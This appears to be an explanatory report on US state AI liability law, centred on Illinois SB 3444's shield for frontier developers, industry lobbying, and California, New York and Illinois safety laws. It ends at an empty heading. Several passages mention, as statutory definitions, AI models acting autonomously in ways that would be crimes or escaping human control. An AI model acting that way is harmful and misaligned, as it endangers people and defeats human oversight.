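# Why AI companies seek liability rules in state legislatures

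## How liability law is made in the United States

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States this duty is mostly a matter of state law, so each state's legislature and courts decide who pays when a product injures someone. Makers of cigarettes and pesticides have lobbied state legislatures for decades. Since 2025 AI companies have also lobbied them, opposing some bills, backing others and supplying wording for still others. One 2026 Illinois bill would limit developers' liability for AI disasters. However, much of the industry has fought state AI laws outright, and the main state AI safety laws create little new liability.

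### How a tort suit works

An injured person who wants compensation sues under tort law. Judges developed most of it case by case, and legislatures later changed parts of it by statute, according to *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer. People can sue over a new technology even if no law has been passed about it, because tort liability applies unless a statute provides otherwise, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. A company that wants protection from tort suits therefore usually needs lawmakers to act, whereas a company that opposes a safety bill only needs the bill to fail.

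Most suits rest on negligence, or carelessness. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

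Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine and the user ends up in the hospital. To win a negligence claim, the user has to show that the developer skipped a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as testing the model's medical answers, and that the precaution would have prevented the injury.

Recklessness is harder to prove because it means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The patient would need evidence, probably internal messages or test results, that the developer knew about the dangerous advice and released the model anyway. Strict liability is easier to prove because it doesn't require fault. Its best-known form is products liability, where the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. The duty to warn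 is a maker's obligation to tell users about a product's dangers.

Courts have only partly settled which of these standards governs AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida partly addressed this question in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed the parts of the product liability claim that rested on what the chatbot expressed. It also let the plaintiff proceed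 against Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Negligence law also has gaps. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer's carelessness causes an AI sales agent to malfunction and defraud a customer. The customer can't recover the loss under existing doctrine, because the duty to prevent purely financial loss is narrow. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen that duty, but a legislature could widen or narrow it first.

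### Four ways a statute changes the outcome

A statute can change the standard of fault. If a state replaces negligence with recklessness for AI developers, a hospital patient will lose if they can prove careless testing but not that anyone knew of the danger. Statutes can also help plaintiffs. For example, a 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which removes a defense but doesn't change the standard of fault.

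A statute also settles who may sue under it. A private right of action lets injured people sue, not only public officials. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which governs fingerprints and face scans, gives that right to anyone aggrieved by a violation, and at least two federal courts have let consumer claims under it proceed against makers of AI-enabled products. The usual alternative is attorney general enforcement, in which only the state's chief legal officer may sue under the statute. That official has a limited staff and many other cases, so companies can expect fewer suits. An injured person can still bring ordinary tort claims, such as negligence, unless the statute rules them out.

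A statute that bars or limits lawsuits against a class of defendants is a liability shield. When a company has to earn the shield by meeting stated conditions, it is a safe harbor, and the dispute becomes what counts as compliance. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version for AI agents that grants immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. If publishing a safety plan is enough to qualify, the patient may lose even though the plan was poor. The patient may still lose if an independent auditor has to test the model first, but the dangerous advice is more likely to be found before anyone takes it.

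Finally, a legislature can cap damages without changing the right to sue. Successful plaintiffs can recover their financial losses, money for pain and suffering, and punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was especially bad. A cap on any of these lowers what a company must pay and makes expensive cases less worth bringing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), states made suits over defective products much easier starting in the 1960s by adopting strict liability, but many states passed limits on recovery starting in the 1980s.

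### Preemption, from Washington and from the state capital

All of this state law is open to preemption, which means that a higher government's law can override it. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption* that Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption. Courts infer it when federal rules fill a whole field (as in nuclear safety), when a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or when the state law obstructs a federal goal. The Supreme Court has sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but not consistently. A federal AI law that didn't mention tort suits could therefore lead to years of litigation over whether it preempts them.

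A federal standard can be a floor, meaning a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, meaning a maximum that they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones, but not weaker ones.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors and ceilings differ more than they appear to, because a floor leaves room for other regulators and for lawsuits, while a ceiling shuts out both. A ceiling also shuts out the evidence that trials bring to light, so nobody else can correct the federal choice if it is wrong or goes out of date. Defenders of ceilings answer that a ceiling is meant to provide certainty, so that manufacturers can plan around one rule. Congress can also compromise by including a savings clause, which protects some state law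 from federal override. In one common form, which Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) describes, complying with the federal statute does not relieve anyone of liability under state law.

Congress had passed no national AI standard by August 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed health-related AI lawsuits. One proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would set a federal minimum for AI developers' product liability and let states adopt stronger protections, as the law firm Leake & Andersson explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Trump administration wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that displaces conflicting state laws, and in the meantime it is challenging such laws in court. Its first win came in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later,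 and the court halted enforcement within days, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Judges can still apply ordinary tort law to AI, as Bloomberg Government explains in *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*.

States can preempt city laws, much as Congress can preempt state laws. Briffault (2023), in *Preemption of City Authority in America*, counts roughly 41 states that prohibit local regulation of ride-hailing, 43 that preempt local pesticide rules and 22 that preempt local limits on young people's access to tobacco. Many state preemption laws forbid local regulation but set no state standard to replace it. A company that fails to block a city's rule can therefore ask the state legislature to preempt it, and a single state law can stop every city in the state from adopting similar rules.

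### Why a company cannot move away from tort law

When a dispute involves more than one state, as when a product made in one state injures someone in another, the court uses choice-of-law rules to decide which state's law applies. The Ohio Supreme Court set out a common method in *Morgan v. Biro Manufacturing Co.* (1984). The court presumes that the law of the place of injury applies unless another state has a more significant relationship to the lawsuit. To decide whether one does, it considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centered.

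In *Alley v. MTD Products, Inc.* (2020), for example, a Pennsylvania resident sued after a tire rim on his snow thrower burst and injured his hand. The manufacturer was based in Ohio and had designed and tested the machine there. Ohio's ten-year cutoff for product suits would have ended the case, but Pennsylvania had no such cutoff. The federal appeals court applied Pennsylvania law because Alley had bought the machine, used it and been injured there, and because the maker of a nationally marketed product "could not expect Ohio law to apply everywhere."

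When the purchase, the victim's home and the injury are all in one state, courts usually apply that state's law. *Choice of Law for Products Liability* (Symeonides 2004) reviewed product cases from 1989 to 2004 and found that courts did so 79% of the time, whichever side the law favored. A case would fit this pattern if someone subscribed to a chatbot at home and was harmed there.

Outside products liability, courts lean toward the victim. Symeonides (2024), in *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts*, looked at cases where the conduct happened in one state and the injury in another:

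| Which state's law favored the victim | Cases | Courts applied that law |
|---|---|---|
| State of injury | 48 | 43 (90%) |
| State of conduct | 57 | 47 (82%) |

If courts treated negligence claims against AI developers the same way, a developer would gain little from a lenient home state, but a strict home state's law could apply to it in lawsuits across the country. California's law would then matter more, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their headquarters there. This inference is less certain for products liability claims, which Symeonides left out of the 2024 analysis because their contacts are spread over more states.

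Corporate charters work in nearly the opposite way. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors and its shareholders. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, restated in 2025 that this holds "with rare exception." A company can therefore choose Delaware's corporate law by filing papers there, even if it has no office in the state. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law* points out that Delaware could not compete for charters if courts instead applied the law of the state where a company has its headquarters.

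No such filing exists for torts. A state law that limits a company's liability mostly applies to injuries in that state, so nationwide protection requires either a federal limit on liability or laws in a great many states.

### Six explanations for going to the states

If one state's law protects so little, it is not obvious why a company would lobby state legislatures. Political scientists use the term "venue shopping" for taking a policy demand to whichever body is most likely to grant it, and some have measured how often lobbyists do this and how often legislatures copy bills. But the term does not explain why a state legislature would be the better choice. There are at least six possible reasons, and they overlap, so the timing and wording of a campaign are better evidence of a company's reasons than the presence of its lobbyists in a state capital.

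The simplest explanation is that states make tort law, so companies worried about lawsuits go to state legislatures. If that is the reason, we should expect companies to ask for changes to the rules on lawsuits, such as immunity or a higher standard of fault, and to keep going to the states even in years when Congress is busy legislating on their industry. A campaign about safety reports or licenses that did not seek to change tort rules would be evidence against this explanation.

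Companies may instead turn to the states as a second choice, because Congress is deadlocked. If so, a company would try Congress first, go to the states after a federal bill stalls, and lose interest in them once a federal law passes. A company that went to the states before asking Congress for anything would not fit this explanation.

Some legislatures also meet for only a few months and give members few staff, so members save work by using a model bill, a ready-made draft written for use in many legislatures. If companies seek rules from state legislatures because members have few staff, the final laws should keep almost all of the companies' wording, and companies should succeed mainly in the states with the fewest aides. California and New York have large professional staffs, so success there would need another explanation.

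An early law can become a template for other states, which researchers call policy diffusion. The Congressional Research Service notes that many state consumer protection statutes follow model acts or a federal statute. Federal bills can also borrow from state-level models. The AI LEAD Act draws partly on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings state legislators and businesses together to draft bills. If a company wants a template, it will probably care which state goes first and cite that state's law elsewhere, and later bills will probably use the same definitions and thresholds.

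Companies may also back a mild law to head off a harsher one. The main evidence for this motive is timing. Support should come after a stricter bill, ballot measure or city ordinance gains a real chance of passing, and the company's version should leave out the provision the company most wants to avoid, often the private right of action. The explanation fails if no stricter measure was under consideration.

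The last possibility is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company gains from differences between states by arranging to fall under the more favorable rules. Choice-of-law rules make this difficult for torts, but it can work for charters, licenses and other rules that depend on where a company sets up. Companies seeking arbitrage would likely relocate to the state with the most favorable rules, or launch there first. They would also likely have little interest in uniform laws, so a company that lobbies for matching laws in every large state probably has another goal.

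## The 2026 Illinois bill to limit liability for AI disasters

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 is the clearest case so far of an AI company backing a limit on its own liability in a state legislature. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat from Chicago, filed it in February 2026 and called it "an initiative of OpenAI," according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* in the newsletter Transformer. In Illinois politics, that phrase usually means an outside group asked a legislator to sponsor the bill. The bill would have protected developers of the largest AI models from lawsuits over certain disasters, even ones that a more careful company would have prevented. OpenAI testified for the bill in April, but in May it told the state senate that it did not support the liability protection.

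### Which models and which disasters

The protection covered only frontier models, which the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably qualify, according to Wired reporting cited by the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026).

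Lawmakers normally use a threshold like this to decide which companies carry extra duties, as the EU's AI Act does at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. SB 3444 instead used it to decide which companies got protection from liability. A startup that spent $40 million training a smaller model would still have been liable for ordinary carelessness, while OpenAI would not.

The disaster also had to be a "critical harm." It had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, and the model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Quartz (2026) listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm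 in its own right, but under the bill's wording a weapon that hurt 30 people and did little property damage would not count.

The bill's shield did not cover many large disasters because it applied to only two causes. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug for 150 patients and their doctors follow the recommendation. The doctors' decisions probably count as meaningful human intervention, so the patients could sue the developer for negligence as they can today. The same is probably true if a hacker personally directs a model through an attack on a power grid. But if the model carried out the attack on its own, the developer could claim the shield. The bill therefore gave developers more protection when their models were under less human control. The two causes it covered are also among the dangers that AI safety researchers worry about most.

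### How a developer could qualify

A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely careless.

The developer also had to publish two documents. The first, a safety and security protocol, would outline how the company tests for critical harms, which results would concern it, how it reduces the risks, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The second, a transparency report released with each model, would summarize the test results and the company's response to them. Companies could redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security.

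The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol, and no official had to approve it. The protocol had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model, so a company could write that they would not. The developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release of the frontier model." A company that promised to watch for misuse after release and then closed its monitoring team would have kept its protection from liability, unless a court found the closure reckless. A developer could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated, which would have helped companies that release frequent small updates.

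A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Or it could sign an agreement that gave a US federal agency access to its models, helped the agency evaluate them for dangers such as cyberattacks, and let the government release information about the evaluations of public models. The model did not have to do well in those evaluations. The developer would certify the agreement to the Illinois attorney general. A false certification would violate the act, but the act set no penalty.

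These routes would have required little of the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU code in 2025, and by May 2026 Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with the federal government's AI testing center, as Transformer reported. OpenAI had already asked California for similar treatment in Lehane's August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

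These alternatives were loosely drafted. A developer that used one would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)," which covers both the rule against recklessness and the two documents. A defense lawyer could argue that an EU or federal agreement excused even reckless conduct. The bill's official synopsis points to a narrower reading, in which the agreement replaces only the documents, but a court would have had to settle the question.

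A company could also comply by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. It might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois by obeying California's frontier AI law, which gives no immunity from tort suits.

Finally, the act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, even if the federal rules included no liability shield. If Congress had required safety reports and left tort law alone, people in Illinois would have regained the right to sue for negligence. A company that cared only about immunity would be unlikely to accept such a clause unless it expected Congress to provide immunity too. The clause fits better with OpenAI seeing state law as a stopgap until Congress acted.

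### A worked example with 99 and 150 victims

Suppose a California developer trains a frontier model that controls chlorine dosing for private water companies in Illinois and Texas. The developer publishes both documents and follows its protocol but carelessly omits a test that would have revealed a fault. Nobody at the company knows about the fault, so the company is negligent but not reckless. Acting on its own, the model releases a dangerous amount of chlorine in both states, in circumstances that would make a human operator guilty of a crime. Each victim is seriously injured at home, can prove negligence and would win $2 million. Property damage is small.

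| | 99 victims | 150 victims |
|---|---|---|
| Injured in Illinois | 40 | 60 |
| Injured in Texas | 59 | 90 |
| Suits under Illinois law | Allowed | Barred |
| Suits under Texas law | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developer pays | $198 million | $180 million |

An accident with 99 victims is too small to count as a critical harm, so the shield does not apply and the developer pays all of them, a total of $198 million. With 150 victims, the developer saves $120 million in Illinois but still owes $180 million in Texas. It therefore pays $18 million less for an accident that hurts 51 more people.

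The Texas suits survive because a court would probably apply Texas law to Texans injured in Texas. Those victims would probably sue in Texas or California, because an Illinois judge might apply the Illinois act.

Some of the Illinois victims might also recover damages despite the shield. The careless testing happened in California, and Symeonides found that courts often apply the law of the state where the conduct occurred when that law favors the victim. If a court did that here, all 150 people could recover, for a total of $300 million. The Illinois victims would have a harder time if the court treated the model as a product, because courts favor victims less in product cases. They could also sue the water companies, since the bill protected only the company that trained the model.

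On the bill's wording, protection does begin only at the threshold. The shield covers "critical harms" and nothing smaller. But it is much less clear when a developer has reached the threshold, and several of the uncertainties could work in its favor:

- The definition has no geographic limit. The example counts Texans toward the 100, so their injuries help to bar the Illinois suits. If a court counted only people hurt in Illinois, the 60 victims there would fall short and could sue.
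- The definition does not require a single incident. After five accidents with 20 victims each, a developer could add them together and claim protection for all five.
- Property damage of $1 billion is enough by itself. If the chlorine injured 99 people and did $1.2 billion of damage, the property owners would lose their claims, and the developer could argue that the injured people should lose theirs as well.
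- The bill does not define "serious injury." In an accident with 110 patients, the outcome could depend on whether 11 of them were hurt badly enough.

Lawyers would also have to reverse their usual arguments, with the developer's side trying to prove that its model had hurt more people and the victims' side trying to prove that it had hurt fewer.

A liability shield in one state would block few of the lawsuits that follow a nationwide disaster. Illinois has just under 4% of the US population, so if a disaster injured 1,000 people distributed in proportion to population, the Illinois act would bar about 37 suits. If OpenAI wanted broad protection from liability, SB 3444 could only have been a first step, either as a template for other states or as a precedent to show Congress.

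### OpenAI's testimony, Anthropic's opposition and the end of the bill

Cunningham filed the bill on February 4, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026). Two weeks later it went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media, which heard testimony on it in April. At that hearing, Cunningham presented the bill, which would remove an existing ground for lawsuits. A software industry association opposed new grounds for lawsuits at the same hearing, Cutinello reported in the statehouse publication The Daily Line. The association argued against treating AI as a product, and its representative said that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the First Amendment.

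Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for SB 3444. Niedermeyer argued that inconsistent state requirements could create friction without making anyone much safer, but that state laws could be useful if they led toward a common federal system. An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses in Illinois.

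These are reasons to want the same safety rules everywhere, but they do not explain why someone injured by a careless developer should lose the right to sue. A better argument would be that a company cannot plan for, or insure against, a disaster that could cost it billions of dollars in 50 states with different tort rules, although SB 3444 would have added to those differences unless most other states copied it.

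Anthropic came out against the bill in mid-April. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. That overstates the bill's effect, since it did not limit liability for smaller accidents, reckless conduct or most disasters with a human decision-maker.

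Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had filed the day before SB 3444. Under the bill, as officially summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), frontier developers and large chatbot providers would have to write, publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. It also provided for outside audits of large frontier developers, whistleblower protection, a system for reporting safety incidents to the attorney general, and civil penalties. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure 50 people, half the number in SB 3444.

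Munis adds that SB 3261 would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The official summary mentions civil penalties but no right for families to sue. Anthropic's support for the bill therefore shows that the company would accept more regulation and outside scrutiny and did not want the liability shield, but it is weak evidence that the company wanted more lawsuits.

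The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported SB 3261, also opposed the shield. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired that the group had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and that 90% were against it. Wisor gave neither the exact wording nor the sample size, and SB 3444's exemption was conditional and covered only rare disasters. Fewer people might have objected if the question had explained the conditions, although opposition could fall well below 90% and still be a majority.

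Cunningham was already backing away from the liability shield by then. In an email to Politico sent on or before April 14 and quoted by PPC Land, Cunningham wrote that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would keep holding companies responsible for negligence. OpenAI told Politico that it wanted penalties similar to those in California and New York, though SB 3444 as filed had none.

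OpenAI went further in May, when Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Niedermeyer said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to AI safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 did not require developers to write a safety protocol, publish a report or cooperate with a federal agency unless they wanted the liability shield. Apart from the shield and its conditions, the bill contained almost nothing except a ban on false certifications. The most charitable explanation is that OpenAI saw the bill as a rough draft and expected legislators to add duties and penalties later. OpenAI's April statement to Politico supports that explanation, but it came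 after Wired's report on the bill had drawn criticism, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted in February.

The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On May 22, without a recorded vote, it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started. By then Cunningham was promoting an eight-bill package modeled on laws in California and New York. The senator told Capitol News Illinois that the package would help create a "de facto national standard." SB 3261 continued as SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

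SB 3444 is good evidence that an AI company was willing to support a liability shield publicly, and that it did so in a state legislature because states make tort law. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI mainly wanted the shield, since OpenAI gave it up within weeks and then supported a law without one. The bill could also have been an attempt to prevent a stricter one, most likely SB 3261. But Edly-Allen filed SB 3261 only a day earlier, so OpenAI would have needed to know that it was coming.

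### Should a careless developer pay for a disaster?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University who studies AI liability, objected to the bill's standard of fault. Lior told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually held strictly liable, which means that no one has to prove they acted intentionally or recklessly. Intent would also be very hard to prove when an AI system was involved. PPC Land makes a similar comparison with oil spills and nuclear accidents, where companies must pay regardless of intent.

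Courts have not yet put AI development in the same category as handling explosives or running a reactor, which is the best reply to Lior's comparison. If Ramakrishnan is right that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, SB 3444 would have raised the standard of fault by one step, from carelessness to recklessness, rather than the two that the comparison suggests. The nuclear industry also gets a cap on its total liability in return for stricter rules, under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents.

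But on balance, the nuclear comparison weakens the case for the bill. Price-Anderson ensures there is money for victims. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry's insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs. SB 3444 limited lawsuits without creating a fund or requiring insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, suggested making AI companies buy coverage, because insurers would then have a reason to estimate the risks.

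Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the bill gave developers "near total protection" from liability for extreme events while requiring very little in return. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, thinks companies need the threat of lawsuits to take those risks seriously. Weil is also wary of having the government cover the worst AI losses, as it does for nuclear power, because scientists largely know which rules prevent nuclear accidents but have no comparable agreement about AI.

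A defender of the bill could answer that the shield would block fewer successful lawsuits than Weil implies. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the victims have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their injuries, and the developer will argue that the terrorist's crime broke the causal link. Victims might lose many of these cases under existing law. In that case, the shield would mainly spare developers years of uncertainty, and victims could still sue a company for recklessness if it ignored clear internal warnings.

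This works better for weapons than for the other kind of disaster the bill covered, in which a model acts on its own. In that case there may be no criminal to blame, and the obvious claim is that the developer was negligent in testing the model.

The recklessness standard also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. A company that finds a serious danger through testing and releases the model anyway risks being found reckless, while a company that never ran the test is only careless. The protocol requirement would have reduced this problem a little by making developers describe and carry out some testing. But each developer would have chosen its own tests, so it could have left out the ones most likely to reveal a serious danger.

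### Safe harbors that depend on an outside reviewer

Other proposals require more of companies in exchange for protection. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let AI companies seek voluntary certification from an independent organization. The organization would have checked that a company met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety, and the company would have received protection from certain legal risks, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, requested the bill. Dean Ball, a Fathom fellow and former White House AI adviser who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, helped develop the idea.

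SB 813 addresses the main weakness of SB 3444, which is that a company could qualify with a poor safety plan it had written for itself. In the chlorine example, a competent reviewer might have asked for the missing test. But if companies paid the reviewers and could choose among them, a lenient reviewer would attract more business, and the certificate would mean less.

The bill stalled in the 2025 session. That October, Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, told Axios that a revised version would follow in 2026, with changes to the type of legal protection. He expected similar bills in two other states soon and in more states later, and hoped that the system could "become national, even if it doesn't come federal." Fathom, a nonprofit that does not develop AI models, was therefore using the states to build a template, much as a company might.

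Connecticut has since taken up a version of the idea. In May 2026 its General Assembly passed HB 5222, which Transformer describes as a voluntary pilot program for "Independent Verification Organizations" that assess AI systems. Fathom uses the same name for its reviewers.

### The defenses in Texas and Utah law

Texas and Utah have already enacted defenses for AI companies, but they are much narrower than SB 3444. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defense if someone else used its system for the banned purpose, or if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or through an internal review while substantially following the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework.

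Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, so the defenses protect companies from the state's penalties but not from ordinary tort suits. The 90 Texans in the chlorine example could still sue. Industry pressure had already made the law milder. Representative Giovanni Capriglione sponsored it after industry groups objected to a broader draft that would have put more duties on AI developers and the businesses that use their systems.

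Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to mental health chatbots. Representative Jefferson Moss sponsored the bill, which grew out of work by the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It gives a supplier a defense against certain claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the supplier wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state, kept records of how it developed the chatbot, and was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. Illinois's SB 3444 required a developer to follow its protocol only until the model's release, so a company that stopped taking precautions afterward could have kept its protection from liability in Illinois but would lose the defense in Utah.

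## OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws on frontier AI

In May 2026, the month it disavowed SB 3444's liability shield, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that regulates frontier developers without protecting them from lawsuits. Less than two years earlier, the company had argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. In between, California and New York passed laws that OpenAI found acceptable, and it began asking other states to copy them.

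### The California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down, write a safety plan, get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

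The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis notes that California already has a negligence statute, so the duty of care was not entirely new. The bigger change was to the state's powers, because the attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also have recovered damages, punitive damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation.

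The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. It preserved injured people's existing claims but gave them no new right to sue.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's objections in a letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, dated August 21, 2024. He argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that only the federal government can handle, and that states could work on narrower subjects, such as hiring bias and deepfakes. He also repeated Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Incorporating elsewhere would have done little to protect them from lawsuits.

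Kwon did not mention damages, the duty of care or anything else about liability, so the letter is poor evidence that OpenAI opposed the bill because it feared lawsuits. But a company with that fear would have had good reason to leave it out of a public letter.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security," according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules. He then asked a group of experts for a report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency.

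### The August 2025 letter and California's SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill based on that report. OpenAI lobbied against it too, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the company no longer asked California to stay out of regulating frontier AI altogether. On August 11, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, sent Newsom the letter asking California to recognize commitments companies had made elsewhere.

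Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so it would have complied with California's law without doing anything new. Lehane's best argument was that some tests need classified information and national security expertise that a state doesn't have. That is a reason to leave those tests to federal agencies, but a state doesn't need security clearances to make a company publish its safety plan or report an accident.

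OpenAI mentions liability once in the letter, when it asks California to make sure that small developers don't face "a liability regime that pushes them out of California." It does not ask for this protection for itself.

California accepted only a small part of the proposal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the state's emergency services office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. The office cannot designate the EU code. A developer can follow the designated rules for its incident reports, but it still has to meet the rest of the act.

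The final law, SB 53, dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its shutdown requirement and the attorney general's power to seek damages. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53's approach "very light-touch." Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

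### How New York and Illinois borrowed from California

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and those changes became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the changes replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law.

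The replacement weakened the act in some places and strengthened it in others. CSIS found that New York lost its whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation, which had met fierce opposition. The act's definition of a catastrophe now required 50 victims, as in California, instead of 100, and it also covered models that escape human control. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, while California allows 15 days.

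Illinois legislators acted next, replacing the entire text of an older bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains long passages from the other states' measures. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, including the phrase "theft by false pretense," and its whistleblower section is also largely California's. Its scale of fines, 72-hour deadline and annual registration statement closely follow New York's.

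The audit clause resembles the one in SB 1047. Both require developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to keep the report for five years after withdrawing the model. Both also require the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and Newsom had vetoed it, but its audit requirement became law in another state with OpenAI's support.

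### What the three laws require

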